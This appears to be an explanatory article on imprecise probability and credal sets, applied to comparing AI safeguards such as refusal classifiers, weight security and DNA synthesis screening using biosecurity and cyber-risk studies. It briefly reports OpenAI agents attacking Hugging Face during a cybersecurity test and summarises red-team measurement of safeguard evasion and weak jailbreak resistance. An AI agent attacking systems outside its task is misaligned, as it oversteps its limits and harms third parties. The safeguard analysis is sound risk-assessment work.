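# Imprecise probabilities and the comparison of AI safeguards

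## What does it mean to use a set of probabilities instead of one?

Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that uses a set of probability distributions, rather than a single one, to represent what someone knows about an uncertain matter. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use it when the evidence is too thin or conflicting to support one exact number. Evidence about the effects of AI safeguards often has these problems. A safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with a crime, protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the system), or the checks that suppliers of dangerous materials run on their customers. A company or government with a limited budget has to choose among such measures, usually before anyone knows how much harm each would prevent.

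### Expected value, and a die with three unseen sides

The standard method for choosing under uncertainty starts from a list of states the world might be in. Each state gets a probability, and each option gets a value in each state. The expected value of an option is the average of its values, weighted by the probabilities. If option f has value f₁ in state 1, f₂ in state 2 and so on, and the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

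E(f) = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ.

A ticket that pays $60 if a fair six-sided die lands on one of its two starred sides has an expected value of 2/6 × $60, or $20. Under a single probability distribution, every option has one expected value, so all the options can be ranked from best to worst, with ties where the values are equal. We call this a point ranking.

The method assumes that the evidence determines a single distribution. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives an example in which it does not. A six-sided die is equally likely to land on any side, but the person about to roll it has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If none of the unseen sides has a star, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6; if all three do, it is 4/6. The evidence rules out any probability outside that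 range but does not determine which one within it is correct.

Someone pressed for a single number might notice that one of the three visible sides has a star and answer 1/3. This assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which nobody has checked. Someone else might treat each hidden side as equally likely to be starred or blank, expect one and a half more stars, and answer 2.5/6, which is 5/12. At a price of $22, the $60 ticket loses $2 on average if the probability is 1/3 and gains $3 if it is 5/12. Two sensible ways of filling the same gap in the evidence therefore lead to opposite decisions about whether to buy the ticket.

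The die involves both randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). In the summer school lecture *Imprecise probability foundations*, Quaeghebeur (2026) separates the two by whether more information would help. If we turn over a fourth side and find a star, the range for the chance of a star narrows to between 2/6 and 4/6; if the side is blank, it narrows to between 1/6 and 3/6. If we turn over all six, the range becomes a single number, but we still can't predict the next roll. Reporting only "1/3" hides our ignorance, because a person who had inspected the whole die and counted two stars would report the same number.

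The amount of each kind of uncertainty varies from one risk to another. Lohn contrasts catastrophes caused by AI with cyber intrusions, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. AI catastrophes have no record of repeated events, so most of the uncertainty about them comes from ignorance.

### Credal sets and their expectations

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that a decision-maker regards as compatible with the evidence. Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), suggests picturing the set as a committee. Each member assigns an exact probability to every event, and the whole committee represents the decision-maker's state of belief. For the die, the committee has four members, who put the chance of a star at 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6.

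Each member of the credal set assigns every option an expected value. An option's lower expectation is the smallest of these values, and its upper expectation is the largest. The $22 ticket has a lower expectation of −$12 (at a probability of 1/6) and an upper expectation of +$18 (at 4/6).

Lower and upper expectations can also be read as prices, as Bradley explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*. The lower expectation of a gamble is the most a person would pay for it, and the upper expectation is the least they would sell it for. Someone who knows only three sides of the die would pay up to $10 for the right to $60 on a star and would sell that right for $40 or more, but would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Someone with a single probability has one price for the gamble, and would buy at any price below it and sell at any price above it.

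Many results in the field assume that the credal set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The four-member set for the die is not convex, because it leaves out 1/4, which is halfway between 1/6 and 2/6. No die of this kind has a 1/4 chance of a star, but a person who thought one star and two stars equally likely, and more stars impossible, would rationally give a star a probability of 1/4. Adding all such averages gives the whole interval from 1/6 to 4/6.

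Isaac Levi, the philosopher who did most to develop credal sets, thought that the set should include the averages. He argued that if two members of the committee conflict, any compromise between them is a possible resolution, and someone who is suspending judgement should not exclude it in advance. A known weakness of this argument is that a compromise can treat two events as connected when both members think they are independent. In Bradley's example, two members agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are therefore 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. Under the averaged probabilities of 1/2 for each event, independence would require 1/4.

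The dispute makes no difference to lower and upper expectations, because averaging never produces a value beyond the existing extremes. The four-member set and the full interval yield the same bounds for every bet on the die, so the bounds alone are not enough to identify the set that produced them. According to a theorem in the lecture notes of NC State (2022), the bounds on all expectations recover the original set if and only if it is convex and closed (includes its own boundary).

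Convexity also makes the calculation short. Suppose that finitely many extreme distributions, the corners of the set, generate all the rest by averaging. Then any plausible distribution p is a mixture of the corners with some weights w₁, …, wₖ that are not negative and add up to 1. Probabilities enter an expected value only by multiplication with fixed numbers, so the expectation under p is the same mixture of the corner expectations:

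E(f) under p = w₁E₁(f) + … + wₖEₖ(f).

A weighted average is never below the smallest or above the largest of the numbers averaged. Since the corners belong to the set, the smallest and largest corner values are the lower and upper expectations.

Quaeghebeur works through an example with three outcomes, A, B and O, and a triangular credal set. The option yields 1 on A, 0 on B and –1 on O, so its expected value is the probability of A minus the probability of O.

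| Corner (A, B, O) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| (3/6, 1/6, 2/6) | 1/6 |
| (1/6, 3/6, 2/6) | –1/6 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 4/6) | –3/6 |

The lower expectation is –1/2 and the upper is 1/6. Checking the corners is enough to find both, although the triangle contains infinitely many other distributions. The same method works for the difference in value between two options, because that difference also has an expected value. Checking the corners is not enough to answer every question about the set, since one of three options may be best only at a distribution away from the corners.

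### Why not put probabilities on the probabilities?

A credal set attaches no weights to its members, so they cannot be averaged into one probability. An orthodox statistician will object that a credal set is unnecessary, because someone who does not know how many stars the die has can assign a probability to each number. But that distribution averages to a single probability of rolling a star, which is 5/12 if the four possibilities have equal weight and 4/15 if a die with one star has weight 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. The expected value of the ticket depends only on that average, so the person is back at a point ranking.

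It is also not obvious where the weights should come from. Whether weights are equal depends on how the quantity is described, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. In Bradley's example from climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. The two describe much the same fact, but a uniform distribution over the times is not uniform over the rates. Lohn likewise complains that choosing, say, a uniform or Gaussian distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies.

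The objection still has some force, because the spread of a distribution over probabilities affects how far new evidence moves the estimate. Quaeghebeur compares a coin that landed heads once in two flips with a coin that landed heads in half of two million flips. The usual estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2 for both. One more head should move the first estimate a good deal and the second hardly at all, and a distribution over the coin's bias captures this. But as Bradley points out, the distribution cannot justify preferring to bet on the well-tested coin today, since both bets have the same expected value. Credal sets distinguish the coins before any further flips, because the well-tested coin gets a very narrow range around 1/2 and the other gets a wide one.

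But somebody must decide which distributions go in the set, and an endpoint can be as arbitrary as a point estimate. In the die example, the endpoints come from counting sides. Where there is nothing to count, they have to come from people's judgement. A lecture for BFAS (2025), a society for research on a related theory of evidence, lists the difficulty of eliciting a credal set as one reason not to use one.

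### History

*The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* records Keynes's report that the accepted opinion of his day was that any two degrees of belief can in principle be compared on a numerical scale. Keynes rejected this in his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, holding that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in magnitude. *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years* (Zappia 2023) interprets these non-numerical probabilities as intervals. Bradley's *Historical appendix* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more guarded, because Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between propositions and not a strength of belief. From the 1970s, Levi based a theory of rational belief on sets of distributions, and insisted that a person may refuse to name one number out of a "very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. In economics, Gilboa and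 Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* showed in 1989 which conditions on a person's preferences amount to ranking options by their smallest expected utility over a closed convex set of probabilities. Two years later, the statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built a general theory on buying and selling prices and gave the field its usual name.

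### Where a set comes from, and what it does to a comparison

Disagreement among experts is the most obvious source of a credal set. Lohn cites a study in which a group sceptical of existential catastrophe from AI put its likelihood at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The average is about 0.13, which neither group gave. A credal set can keep both estimates instead of averaging them.

Even when each separate estimate is exact, rival models of how events are related can produce a set of probabilities. Suppose two safeguards are each known to miss 10 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both safeguards, 10 percent do, and if no attack defeats both, none do. Quaeghebeur and Bradley both give the general rule that when nobody knows how events A and B depend on each other, the probability that both occur can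 lie anywhere from the larger of zero and P(A) + P(B) – 1 to the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

Limited data is the remaining source, and Quaeghebeur's example of it shows how a credal set can affect a choice. A doctor has two treatments whose effectiveness depends on blood group. Treatment 1 scores 0.5 for group A, 0.6 for B, 0.7 for AB and 0.1 for O; treatment 2 scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. A cheap test on a sample of eight people finds one AB and two O, but it cannot tell A from B, so each of the other five could be either.

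| Make-up of the five | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All group A | 0.425 | 0.4875 |
| All group B | 0.4875 | 0.425 |

The two treatments have the same lower and upper expectations, but they are not equally good. They tie only where A and B have equal shares. On every other plausible distribution one of them is better, and which one depends on the relative shares of A and B, which the test did not measure. A more expensive test would show which. If it found three people in group A and two in B, for example, treatment 2 would be better, by 0.4625 to 0.45.

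People who choose among AI safeguards are often in the position of the doctor with the cheap test, and they may have no better test available. When some plausible distributions favour one safeguard and some favour the other, someone who must fund only one needs to know whether either can still be called better and, if not, how to choose and how to defend the choice. Several decision rules exist for such cases, but they do not all lead to the same choice.

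## How much is known about what AI safeguards achieve?

Many attempts to put numbers on AI safeguards come from biology, where the worry is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The two most important safeguards here are for AI companies to make their models refuse such requests and resist jailbreaking (attempts to get round the refusal), and for makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

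### A joint forecast for two safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies had also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

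Together, the two safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. Someone who can fund only one of them needs to know how much each contributes, but a joint forecast is compatible with any split. Model safeguards might account for all of the reduction, or screening might. Each might even achieve the whole reduction alone, if every attack they stop needs both a helpful model and a careless supplier.

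The model safeguards in this forecast also combine different measures. According to the institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the scenario required developers both to keep the weights of frontier models private and to guard against jailbreaking. Even a separate forecast for the model safeguards would not show how much a company's classifiers contribute.

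The medians also don't measure how much the experts disagreed. The memo's charts put a 95 percent confidence interval around each median, but that interval measures uncertainty about the group's median. It would narrow if the institute surveyed more people, even if they disagreed just as much. The expert who gave the median answer to one question may also not have given the median answer to the next, so 0.85 points may not be any one expert's estimate of what the safeguards achieve.

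AI has already reached at least one of the study's capability thresholds. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failing virology experiments. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, as TIME reported, and most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second threshold, for long-form questions about biological threats. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post from an AI evaluation organisation, adds that o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

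Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast implied an annual risk of 1.5 percent only months after they made it. The assumption that half of non-experts could synthesise influenza is harder to check, because it concerns what people can do in a laboratory rather than what a model can answer.

### A test in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

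Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on these figures alone, AI might have cut novices' chances of success by three quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

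The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. With it, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. Still, people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the procedures, which is some reason to think that the true effect is positive.

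The models in the trial had no active safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help a safeguard would have to take away. This limits what the safeguard can prevent. If AI multiplies the success rate by r, a perfect classifier that returned everyone to the rate without AI would prevent a share 1 – 1/r of the successes. For r = 1.42 the share is 30 percent, and for r = 2.62 it is 62 percent. For r = 0.74 it is negative, because the classifier would block advice that made novices less likely to succeed. This calculation is per attempt, so it leaves out the possibility that AI leads more people to try.

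Tests on a screen produce a very different figure. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval lies wholly above the one for a typical laboratory task. The two results are compatible because answering questions about an experiment is different from doing it, and participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But combining them into one number for how much AI helps an attacker requires deciding how much of an attack resembles each kind of test. In the screen-based study, 89.6 percent of participants also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which is evidence, though self-reported, that those safeguards were weak in practice.

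Neither result is much help in assessing screening. Hong and colleagues supplied their participants with laboratory materials, so the trial left out the step at which a DNA manufacturer could refuse a customer. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### How forecasters responded to the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast was a success rate of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent.

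The same people estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01 to 0.725 percent.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The range of answers to questions about future trials also became much narrower. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign of growing consensus, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may come from people moving towards the group, which would not make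 the range any more likely to contain the truth.

The 0.3 percent figure comes from a survey taken after o3 had passed the virology threshold. In the earlier study, the median expert had put the risk at 1.5 percent if that threshold was passed. The two studies had different participants and defined an outbreak differently, so the comparison is loose. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with forecasts of the form "the risk if X happens", because forecasters may not stand by them once X has happened.

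### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

The surveys treat a safeguard as either present or absent. A developer can learn more about its own safeguards by hiring red teams, testers who try to get past them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), show how to turn red-team results into a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

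The red team first measures effort by recording how long it takes to get harmful help from the protected assistant. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer may test them separately and combine the results. Combining them already requires an assumption about how often the same attacks defeat more than one safeguard.

The developer then puts the result into an "uplift model". The model first estimates the risk without the assistant, based on how long a novice would take to cause harm by other means and how willing novices are to spend that time. It then estimates the risk if the developer released the assistant with no safeguards, and reduces that figure according to the effort that the red team measured. The output is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without the assistant.

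The input that matters most is how many people the extra work would deter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people would like to cause a certain harm. Without AI, the work takes so long that only 10 of them would persist, but with an unprotected assistant 100 would. The red team finds that the safeguards add 50 hours of work. If 20 people would still persist, the protected assistant adds 10 attackers to the original 10. If 80 would, it adds 70. The red team's finding is the same in both cases, but the estimate of added risk is seven times as high in the second.

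A red team cannot settle which case is real, because it measures how long evasion takes, not how long a malicious person will keep trying. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* accordingly lists threat modelling and tests of dangerous capabilities as inputs to the uplift model, alongside the red team's results. It also recommends that developers keep measuring after release, for example by paying outsiders who report ways round the safeguards. That would keep the estimate of the effort needed for evasion up to date, but the estimate of people's willingness to make that effort would still rest on judgement.

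Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, faces the same gap. He models epidemics started deliberately by lone attackers or very small groups, using six parameters that include how many people have the relevant education, what share of them could make a virus and what share would try in a given year. Such attempts have almost no historical record, and his estimates of the share who would try run from about 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology to 0.01 per million among people without a science degree. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, his estimate of the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent around the higher figure. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

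### How nine models of cyberattack handle uncertainty

For cyberattacks, some of these inputs can come from data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. Each model combines four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

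The researchers first choose a set of attack scenarios and break each one into stages. They then use threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the four factors for a world with little or no use of AI. Next, they choose indicators of AI capability, here scores on two sets of hacking tasks called Cybench and BountyBench, and ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score. Finally, they combine the answers by simulation.

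The step that lacks data is the one from a score to a change in risk. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the links between capability and risk are too complex for a direct formula, so expert judgement has to fill the gap. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied it for only one of the nine models. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. These simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did and expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes calibration against real outcomes as an unresolved problem for this approach. It adds that groups of human experts differ so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

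The product of the factors is more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose an expert is 90 percent confident that each of the four estimates is within a factor of three of the true value, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90 percent range for the product extends a factor of nine in either direction. If they are perfectly correlated, it extends a factor of 81. Whoever runs the simulation has to assume one of these or something in between, and there may be little evidence on how one person's errors are related.

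Murray and colleagues draw random samples from each expert's estimates and then pool the samples into a single mixture. The mixture is wide when experts disagree, but it has only one average, which brings back a point ranking. Leaving the samples unpooled would keep the disagreement visible. Each expert's samples would then have their own average, and the lowest and highest of these averages are a lower and an upper expectation for the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

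Risks can also come from sources that a risk model leaves out. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. A risk model that starts with a number of malicious people does not include that route.

### Building a credal set from these estimates

Suppose a funder can pay for either model safeguards or DNA screening, at the same price, and wants to prevent as many epidemics as possible. An epidemic that would occur with neither safeguard in place either depends on help from AI or would happen without it. Model safeguards can prevent only the first kind, while screening can prevent both, because a supplier can turn away a suspicious customer wherever the customer got the instructions.

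Suppose, using invented figures, that model safeguards prevent 80 percent of the epidemics that depend on AI, and that screening prevents 40 percent of epidemics whether or not they depend on AI. If q is the probability that an epidemic depends on AI, model safeguards prevent a share 0.8q of all epidemics and screening prevents a share of 0.4. Model safeguards therefore prevent more epidemics than screening if q is above one half, and fewer if it is below.

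The studies suggest values for q. If AI multiplies the risk by r, the share of the risk that depends on AI is 1 – 1/r, as in the calculation for the laboratory trial.

| Source of the estimate | r | q | Model safeguards prevent | Screening prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 0.30 | 24% | 40% |
| Parry and colleagues: if a later trial finds a fivefold gain from AI | 2.3 | 0.57 | 46% | 40% |
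| Forecasting Research Institute: if half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | 4.2 | 0.76 | 61% | 40% |
| Righetti: if AI coaches both laboratory work and planning | 6.7 | 0.85 | 68% | 40% |

A credal set that admits every value of q from 0.30 to 0.85 gives model safeguards a lower expectation of 24 percent and an upper expectation of 68 percent. The expectation for screening is 40 percent whatever the value of q, so which safeguard has the higher expectation depends on which plausible distribution is used.

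The overall level of risk does not appear in this calculation. Forecasters' estimates of the probability of an outbreak differ 200-fold. This disagreement matters a great deal to whether either safeguard is worth its price, but it does not affect which one prevents more unless people who expect a higher risk also expect a larger share of it to come from AI. To compare the safeguards, the funder needs to know how the risk divides between routes, and the headline figures in these studies provide much less information about that.

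The boundaries of the set depend on several choices that the evidence does not settle. The value of q in the first row of the table is based on the assumption that risk rises by the same factor as laboratory success. Forecasters thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, which suggests that this value should be lower. The values in the other three rows are based on capabilities that AI may not yet have. A funder who leaves out those three rows for that reason will find that screening is always better on the remaining set, while a funder who leaves out the first row, because the trial used models from 2025, will find that model safeguards are always better.

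The rows also describe different events. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, while Righetti considers only deliberate attacks by lone actors and very small groups, where AI could plausibly make a larger proportional difference. Each row is also a central estimate, and the individual answers behind it vary. We could widen the set to include individual answers, but we would have to decide whose. Using the middle half of the answers excludes half of the respondents by design, while including everyone lets one eccentric forecaster determine the boundary.

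The invented 80 and 40 percent would need ranges too, and the result depends on how we combine them with the range for q. Suppose one expert thinks 80 percent of the risk depends on AI and model safeguards would stop half of that part, while another thinks 50 percent depends on AI and the safeguards would stop 80 percent of it. Both conclude that model safeguards prevent 40 percent of epidemics. If we record only the range for each question, we have to allow for 50 percent of 50 percent and for 80 percent of 80 percent, so the result runs from 25 to 64 percent even though both experts say 40. Keeping each person's answers together avoids this, but it requires surveys to publish individual answers, not just medians.

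## When is neither of two safeguards better than the other?

The evidence on real safeguards has too many gaps for a clear worked comparison. An invented case with round numbers makes it easier to see how a decision rule applies to a credal set.

### The four-safeguard example

Suppose a funder can afford one safeguard against the next serious attempt to misuse a powerful AI model. The attacker will either use the model through the developer's hosted service, as ordinary customers do, or run a copy of its weights. Let p be the probability that the attempt comes through the service. The funder's evidence only narrows p to between 0.3 and 0.7 inclusive, so the credal set has one distribution for each p in that interval. The interval and the figures for harm averted are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

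| Safeguard | Harm averted, hosted service | Harm averted, copied weights | Expected harm averted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service classifiers | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 to 7 |
| Weight security | 0 | 10 | 10 – 10p | 3 to 7 |
| Supplier screening | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Identity checks | 4 | 1 | 1 + 3p | 1.9 to 3.1 |

Classifiers run on the developer's own servers, so a thief who has copied the weights can run the model without them. Weight security does not stop customers from misusing the service. Supplier screening works against both thieves and these customers. Identity checks on the service's users are a weaker obstacle to misuse than classifiers, but we suppose that they also deter a few thieves who would need an account to study the model first.

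The funder has to assume that p stays the same whichever safeguard she buys. Troffaes (2018) makes this assumption for simplicity in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, a survey of decision rules. The assumption is strong here, because an attacker who learns that the weights are well guarded may switch to the service. Without this assumption, each safeguard would need its own range for p.

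### Comparing ranges and comparing differences

Interval dominance is the rule that rejects an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. If L stands for the lower expectation and U for the upper, option f eliminates option g when

L(f) > U(g).

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) point out in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* that comparing every option with the one that has the highest lower expectation is enough. In the example, that option is supplier screening, at 4.5. Identity checks have an expectation of at most 3.1, so the rule rejects them. Classifiers and weight security can both reach 7, so the rule keeps them.

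The funder didn't need any probabilities to reject identity checks, because supplier screening averts more harm on both routes. But suppose that no supplier will cooperate and screening is off the list. The highest lower expectation is now 3, the upper expectation of identity checks is 3.1, and interval dominance keeps all three remaining safeguards. Yet classifiers avert more expected harm than identity checks on every plausible distribution. The difference is

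10p – (1 + 3p) = 7p – 1,

which is 1.1 at p = 0.3 and rises to 3.9 at p = 0.7.

The ranges overlap only because the lowest figure for classifiers (3, when p is 0.3) and the highest figure for identity checks (3.1, when p is 0.7) come from different distributions. The overlap is therefore no reason to doubt that classifiers are better.

Maximality avoids this mistake by looking at the difference between two options on each distribution. It rejects g only if some single alternative f has a higher expectation on every plausible distribution. For a credal set that includes its boundary, this is the same as

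L(f – g) > 0.

The corners of this credal set are p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, so it is enough to check each difference there.

| Comparison | Difference | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers minus weight security | 20p – 10 | –4 | 4 |
| Classifiers minus screening | 10p – 4.5 | –1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight security minus screening | 5.5 – 10p | 2.5 | –1.5 |
| Classifiers minus identity checks | 7p – 1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
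| Screening minus identity checks | 3.5 – 3p | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Weight security minus identity checks | 9 – 13p | 5.1 | –0.1 |

Identity checks are worse than both classifiers and screening at every value of p in the set, so maximality rules them out whether or not screening is available. It permits each of the other three safeguards, because no single alternative is better than it at every value of p in the set. Maximality permits screening even though screening is never the best of the three at any value of p, which some people regard as a flaw in the rule.

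Maximality never keeps an option that interval dominance rejects. If L(f) is above U(g), then on any plausible distribution the expectation of f is at least L(f) and the expectation of g is at most U(g), so f is better and maximality rejects g too. Interval dominance can keep an option that maximality rejects, as the case without screening shows. Troffaes gives another example, in which a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70 and someone chooses among six bets. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expectation whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, so maximality rejects the second. Interval dominance keeps the second because its upper expectation, 2.78, is above the highest lower expectation among the six bets, 2.35.

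Interval dominance is still useful as a first filter. For n options, it requires calculating 2n expectations, while maximality can require n² − n differences. A funder with 40 proposals would calculate 80 expectations for interval dominance and up to 1,560 differences for maximality. Since interval dominance never removes anything that maximality would keep, she can apply it first and then apply maximality to the remaining proposals.

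Under both rules, narrowing the credal set leaves the same surviving options or fewer. If the funder could discard every value of p below 0.6, classifiers would avert at least 6 units and weight security would avert at most 4, so only classifiers would survive.

### Incomparable safeguards are not equal

Classifiers and weight security have the same range, from 3 to 7, but like the doctor's two treatments, they are not equally good. They tie only at p = 0.5. At every other value of p, one is better, by as much as 4 units. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) defines indifference so that someone who follows maximality is indifferent between two options only if their expected values are equal on every plausible distribution.

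A standard way to tell whether two options are equally good or incomparable is to make one slightly better and see whether it then beats the other. Suppose engineers improve the classifiers so that they avert 0.3 more units of harm on either route, 10.3 and 0.3 instead of 10 and 0. The improved classifiers are better than the plain ones for every p. But their advantage over weight security is 20p – 9.7, which runs from –3.7 to 4.3 as p goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so they still do not beat it. If the plain classifiers and weight security were equal, the improved classifiers would beat both, since whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. For a funder who was sure that p is 0.5, the two safeguards would tie at 5, and an improvement of 0.001 would break the tie.

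The comparison can stay open even when the improvement is not very small. Classifiers beat weight security at p = 0.3 only if they avert more than 4 extra units on each route.

Some economists and psychologists would object that this difference can't be observed in practice, because the funder must buy something, and on a behaviourist view she prefers whatever she buys, or at least likes it no less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that small improvements make the difference observable. Suppose the funder is willing to buy plain weight security over improved classifiers, and also plain classifiers over weight security improved by the same amount. If her choices reflected a complete ranking, plain weight security would rank at least as high as improved classifiers, and therefore above plain classifiers. Plain classifiers would rank at least as high as improved weight security,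 and therefore above plain weight security. Plain weight security would then rank above itself, so her choices make sense only if she has no complete ranking.

Incomparability is also not transitive. Weight security is incomparable with classifiers, and it is incomparable with identity checks because its advantage over them changes sign just before p reaches 0.7. Yet classifiers are better than identity checks. If incomparable safeguards were equally good, classifiers and identity checks would have to be equally good too.

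Whether a safeguard is acceptable can therefore depend on which others the funder can buy. If the only choices are weight security and identity checks, maximality permits either. If classifiers are added, it still permits weight security but rules out identity checks. Mogensen notes that maximality thus violates expansion consistency, the principle that if two options are both acceptable in a short list, adding more options should leave both acceptable or neither. The principle is sensible for options that are equally good, but much less so for options that nobody has managed to compare, because a new option can beat one of them without beating the other.

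### Incompleteness, parity or vagueness?

The arithmetic leaves open what it means for neither safeguard to be better. The oldest answer in economics is that a person may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Standard theory rules this out by assuming completeness, which means that for any two options a rational person prefers one or is indifferent. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires completeness and showed that much of the theory still holds without it. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) applied the idea to unknown probabilities. If a person's preferences are incomplete but meet the other standard conditions, there is a set of probability distributions such that she prefers one option to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility under every distribution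 in the set. With incomplete preferences there may be no best option, so maximality permits any option to which no other is preferred.

Amartya Sen distinguished between best and maximal options. A best option is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal option is one that no alternative beats. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively traces the maximality rule to his work of 1970. When some options are incomparable, there may be no best one, but there can still be maximal ones, and Sen thought it reasonable to choose any of them. He illustrated this with the story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better, even though either is better than starving. Likewise, each of the four safeguards averts more expected harm than buying nothing for every plausible p, so the funder's inability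 to rank them does not justify leaving the money unspent.

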